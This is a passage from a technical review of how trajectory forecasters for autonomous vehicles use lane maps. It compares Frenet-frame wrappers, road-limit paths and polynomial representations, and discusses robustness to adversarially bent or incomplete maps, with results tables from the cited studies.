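x(s, d) = r(s) + d · n(s)

Here r(s) is the point s metres along the centreline, and n(s) is a unit vector perpendicular to the centreline at that point.

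Suppose a lane runs straight for 5 m and then curves left with a radius of 15 m. A car has driven along the middle of the lane at a steady 9 m/s for two seconds. In the straightened scene its history runs from (−18, 0) to (0, 0), and continuing the same motion for three seconds leads to (27, 0). These are the numbers for a straight road, so the bend has vanished. To map the endpoint back, note that 22 of the 27 metres lie on the curve, which turns the car through 22/15 = 1.47 radians, or 84°. The endpoint is therefore

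x = 5 + 15 sin 84° ≈ 19.9 m, y = 15(1 − cos 84°) ≈ 13.4 m

in the middle of the lane. Without the wrapper, the same extrapolation would end at x = 27, y = 0, which is 11.6 m from the centreline.

Straightening alone would also remove the curves that make drivers slow down. The wrapper therefore replaces the direction of each lane point with the lane's curvature, so the network can still learn to predict lower speeds on sharp bends. One distortion remains for vehicles away from the centreline. A car 1.5 m inside the centreline of the example curve passes 10 m of centreline for every 9 m it drives, but the wrapper leaves its recorded speed unchanged.

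### What the wrapper gains and costs

The table compares both forecasters with and without the wrapper. The last row is the fixed-acceleration rule applied along each candidate centreline, with no learning.

| Forecaster | minADE, original roads | Off-road probability, double turn | minADE, double turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.772 m | 67.1% | 2.57 m |
| MultiPath++ with wrapper | 0.837 m | 3.7% | 1.13 m |
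| LaneGCN | 0.645 m | 63.9% | 2.37 m |
| LaneGCN with wrapper | 0.737 m | 3.5% | 0.99 m |
| Lane-following rule | 2.410 m | 1.1% | 2.18 m |

The rule's predictions leave the road even less often than the wrapped networks' do, because any method that follows the bent lanes passes the off-road check almost automatically. The wrapper's low off-road rates are therefore partly a result of its design and don't show that the networks have learned to reason about roads. Displacement error is better evidence of learning, because the wrapped networks' error is about a third of the rule's on ordinary roads and about half on double turns.

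On ordinary roads, the wrapper raised minADE by 8% for MultiPath++ and 14% for LaneGCN. Choosing the wrong lane explains some of this increase. When Hallgarten and colleagues gave the wrapped networks the centreline the driver would follow, minADE fell to 0.808 m for MultiPath++ and 0.716 m for LaneGCN, both still higher than without the wrapper.

The wrapped forecasts on bent roads are also far from precise. The most probable path ended more than 2 m from the end of the recorded path in 70 to 88% of bent scenes, compared with 54 to 60% of original scenes. For bent scenes, the comparison uses a bent version of the recorded path, which is only a rough reference.

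Most of the remaining off-road forecasts occur near lane forks. If a vehicle has just passed a fork, the software assigns it to one branch and may never consider the other. The network can partly make up for this by predicting a path well away from its reference centreline. In one ordinary scene, the software found only the straight branch, but both wrapped networks still predicted the right turn. Such paths are less accurate, though, and some of their points fall slightly off the road. Starting the search a few metres behind the vehicle would find both branches and might fix many of these cases.

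### Paths between two limits

A frame built on a single lane is awkward for lane changes, so Abouelazm and colleagues group all the lanes that lead in one permitted direction, such as straight ahead or right. Their software searches the map for lanes the vehicle can reach and traces the outermost left and right boundaries of each group. A scene in Argoverse 2 has three or four permitted directions on average, and the method keeps at most six. Each boundary becomes a smooth chain of up to 150 points, 1 m apart.

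For each pair of points Lᵢ and Rᵢ on the two limits, the network outputs a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The path goes through

pᵢ = wᵢLᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)Rᵢ

If the limits are 1.9 m either side of the centreline, a weight of 0.6 puts the path 0.38 m left of centre. No weights can put the path over the kerb on such a lane.

This path has no timing yet. The network also predicts an acceleration profile, with one value of at most 8 m/s² in either direction for each time step, and this determines how far the vehicle gets. A path-tracking layer called pure pursuit then steers a simulated vehicle along the path. At each step it takes the point 10 m further along and measures how far that point lies to the vehicle's side. If the distance is x, the layer sets the curvature to

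κ = 2|x| / 10²

A point 1.5 m to the side gives a curvature of 0.03 per metre, or a turn with a radius of about 33 m. The simulated vehicle's positions are the final forecast.

Abouelazm and colleagues built this into HPTR and compared it with the original network.

| Test | HPTR | HPTR with road limits |
|---|---|---|
| HOR, all bends | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| SOR, all bends | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| minADE, ordinary scenes | 0.88 m | 0.95 m |
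| minFDE, ordinary scenes | 1.71 m | 1.82 m |
| Miss rate, ordinary scenes | 26% | 30% |
| minFDE, left U-turns | 20.19 m | 3.84 m |
| Miss rate, left U-turns | 100% | 100% |

They attribute the remaining off-road points to small errors from smoothing the limits. As with the wrapper, much of the success under attack follows from the design, because the limits bend with the road.

The U-turns are stronger evidence. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the training data contained no U-turns, and the motion histories come from real drivers who made them. HPTR's best forecast ended an average of 20 m from the true endpoint, and the road limits cut that error by 81%. Even so, none of the improved forecasts ended within 2 m of the true endpoint, and the paper doesn't give the number of U-turns tested.

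The added error on ordinary roads comes partly from the tracking layer, because some recorded paths are too noisy for any vehicle to follow exactly. In 28.9% of the recorded paths, at least one step exceeds the team's limits on acceleration or curvature. A simulated vehicle that tracks the recorded paths as closely as those limits allow still has an average error of 0.21 m.

The team's forecasts always stay within these limits, but some may still be undrivable. The limits apply to acceleration and curvature separately, so they would allow a car to take the 12.7 m-radius curve in the scene attack example at 15 m/s. That would require 1.8 g of sideways grip, more than twice what scene attack assumes. Training on real driving should discourage such forecasts, but the design doesn't rule them out.

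The search for road limits also fails in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenes, or about 700 of the 250,000, because the map has gaps. Abouelazm and colleagues leave these cases to future versions of the dataset. A car in traffic would need a second forecaster to handle such cases.

### Tests on unfamiliar real roads

Lane coordinates also removed most of the extra error when Ye and colleagues tested forecasters on real road shapes held out of training. Unlike Hallgarten and colleagues, they use a single centreline per vehicle. The software picks the centreline that best matches the vehicle's motion history overall across two comparisons. The first leaves the centreline in place, and the second slides it sideways onto the vehicle so that only shape matters. Before a fork, both branches match the history equally well, so this method can't predict which one the driver will take.

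The table gives minADE in metres, with x–y coordinates first and the Frenet frame second.

| Method | Familiar road shapes | Unfamiliar road shapes |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.715 → 0.722 | 0.765 → 0.733 |
| WIMP | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.831 → 0.772 |
| HiVT | 0.764 → 0.776 | 0.860 → 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 → 0.828 | 1.969 → 0.998 |

The three networks' error rose by about 1 cm on familiar roads and fell by 3 to 7 cm on unfamiliar ones. These improvements are small, but they come from real roads and driving. The trade-off was larger for the nearest-neighbour method, whose error halved on unfamiliar roads but rose by 31% on familiar ones, presumably because it could no longer look up how vehicles had moved on a road of the same shape.

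A newer approach changes how the forecaster represents the road but doesn't tie its forecasts to a lane. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaces lists of points with polynomials, smooth curves defined by a few numbers. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) develops the idea further. Each piece of lane becomes a curve with four control points, and each motion history becomes a curve with six. This removes some accidental differences between datasets, such as Argoverse 2 storing a straight piece of lane as its two ends while Waymo stores many points along it.

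Yao trained forecasters on one of these datasets and tested them on the other, using a five-second history and a 4.1-second forecast for both. QCNet is a leading forecaster that uses points, and EP-Q is Yao's polynomial counterpart. The table gives minFDE over six forecasts.

| Training data | Test data | QCNet | EP-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 0.70 m | 0.92 m |
| Argoverse 2 | Waymo | 1.02 m | 1.15 m |
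| Waymo | Waymo | 0.70 m | 0.80 m |
| Waymo | Argoverse 2 | 1.21 m | 1.20 m |

EP-Q lost less accuracy than QCNet on the unfamiliar dataset, but it started from a larger error and was still behind QCNet in one direction of transfer and level with it in the other. When only the most probable forecast counted, EP-Q's final error on unfamiliar data was 13 to 14% lower than QCNet's. EP-Q has 0.3 million parameters and QCNet has 7.6 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the polynomials.

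A later experiment in the dissertation comes closer to doing so. Yao built a diffusion model with and without polynomials, trained both versions on Argoverse 2, and measured the average error of the best joint forecast for all target vehicles in a scene. On Waymo, the polynomial version had an error of 0.348 m, compared with 0.458 m for the version without polynomials. On Argoverse 2, its error was higher, at 0.188 m compared with 0.155 m.

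None of this shows that polynomials would help against scene attack. A bend still changes a lane's control points, and the forecast isn't constrained to follow them. The two datasets also differ in much besides road shape, including measurement noise.

### Drivers who leave the road

Vehicles sometimes leave their lane or the road, as when a driver pulls onto a forecourt to park, crosses the centre line to pass a delivery van, or loses control. How well a forecaster can predict these movements depends on how tightly its design ties its predictions to the map.

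Song and colleagues' forecaster, PRIME, is the most restrictive. It generates possible paths along mapped lanes and requires each to end within half a lane's width of a centreline. Its network only ranks these paths, so PRIME can't predict that a car will stop on the verge. Abouelazm and colleagues' method allows predicted paths to change lanes within a permitted direction but not to cross its outer limits, for example by swerving into the oncoming lane. The Frenet wrapper has no such limit, because the offset d can take any value. Hallgarten and colleagues report examples of wrapped networks predicting lane changes and even illegal manoeuvres.

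The usual metrics barely reflect this weakness. If binding a forecaster to the map adds 5 m to its error in one scene out of 200, minADE rises by only 2.5 cm. The restriction even improves the off-road rate, because a forecaster that can never predict a car leaving the road gets a perfect score. A fair test would measure error only on recordings in which the driver left the lane or the road.

Drivers can also appear to leave the road because the map is incomplete. In the 500 Argoverse 2 scenes that deviated most from constant-velocity driving, Yao measured an off-road rate of 14.5% for the recorded paths and attributed most of it to areas missing from the map. A forecaster confined to the mapped road would mispredict these vehicles even when their drivers did nothing unusual.

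### When the map is wrong

In *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested map-dependent forecasters on damaged maps by deleting up to 10% of the map points around each vehicle's true path in Argoverse. The errors of PRIME and DenseTNT, which picks its endpoints from the map, grew several-fold, while those of the team's own forecaster, PiH, rose by 20 to 30%.

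PiH chooses from 80 candidate paths. Sixteen follow mapped lanes, and the other 64 are typical paths from recorded driving that don't depend on the map. Adding these 64 paths also improved accuracy on intact maps, cutting minFDE from 1.29 to 1.20 m, so some independence from the map needn't reduce accuracy in ordinary traffic. It might reduce accuracy on a bent road, because the 64 paths come from ordinary roads and many would run over the kerb.

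Deleted map points are a milder problem than false ones, because a gap leaves the forecaster without a candidate path, while a false lane gives it a wrong path that looks normal. Gogoi and colleagues warn that if a mapping network wrongly outputs a sharp turn, the forecast will be confident and incorrect. Nobody appears to have tested the Frenet wrapper or boundary-guided prediction on a false map, whether the errors come from tampering or from fooled cameras.

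If the real road is straight but the map shows the smooth turn from the scene attack example, a forecast that follows the map would leave the real lane about 15 m ahead and be 11 m off at 30 m. An unmodified LaneGCN that predicted straight driving despite the false turn would be correct.

Smaller changes could also do damage. On a straight centreline with points 2 m apart, an attacker could move alternate points 1 m left and 1 m right, which is within the limit Zheng and colleagues set for their tampering attack. Each 2 m of road would then measure √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 m along the centreline. If the wrapper used these points unsmoothed, a forecast of 27 m along the lane would map back to only about 19 m of real road, an error of 8 m. Smoothing the centreline first would remove most of this error, but it wouldn't remove a smooth false bend.

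Scene attack's software could supply the false maps for a proper test. The tester would bend only the map that the forecaster receives, leave the vehicles and their recorded motion unchanged, and score the forecasts against the recorded path and the real drivable area. LaneGCN and HPTR should each run with and without their repairs, on false bends of every power. Some trials should instead show a straight road where the real one turns, as the camera attacks of Lou and colleagues do. Together with the existing scene attack results, this would show how much each repair improves forecasts on real bends and how much it weakens protection against false maps.

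Several ideas might reduce that trade-off. One is to train forecasters on incomplete maps. *NavMapFusion* (2025) applied this to a network that builds a detailed map from sensor data and a coarse navigation map. When more than 70% of the navigation map's lines were missing, the network did worse than it did with no navigation map. Randomly deleting 10% of the lines during training made it more robust and kept its accuracy competitive when the map was complete. This helps a network handle missing lines, but not necessarily false ones.

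Another option is to pass the map's uncertainty to the network, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* does for the position and type of each map element. With a Frenet wrapper this would come too late, because the wrapper straightens the scene along the doubtful centreline before the network runs. The wrapper itself would have to use the uncertainty, for example by adding a candidate that ignores the map whenever the centreline is doubtful.

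Traffic can also expose a false lane. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which introduced WIMP, proposes giving less weight to mapped lanes that repeatedly disagree with accurate forecasts. If a map shows a bend but car after car drives straight on, the lane soon loses its influence on the forecasts. The check needs enough traffic, so it would offer little protection on a quiet road or against a false map that lasts only a few seconds.
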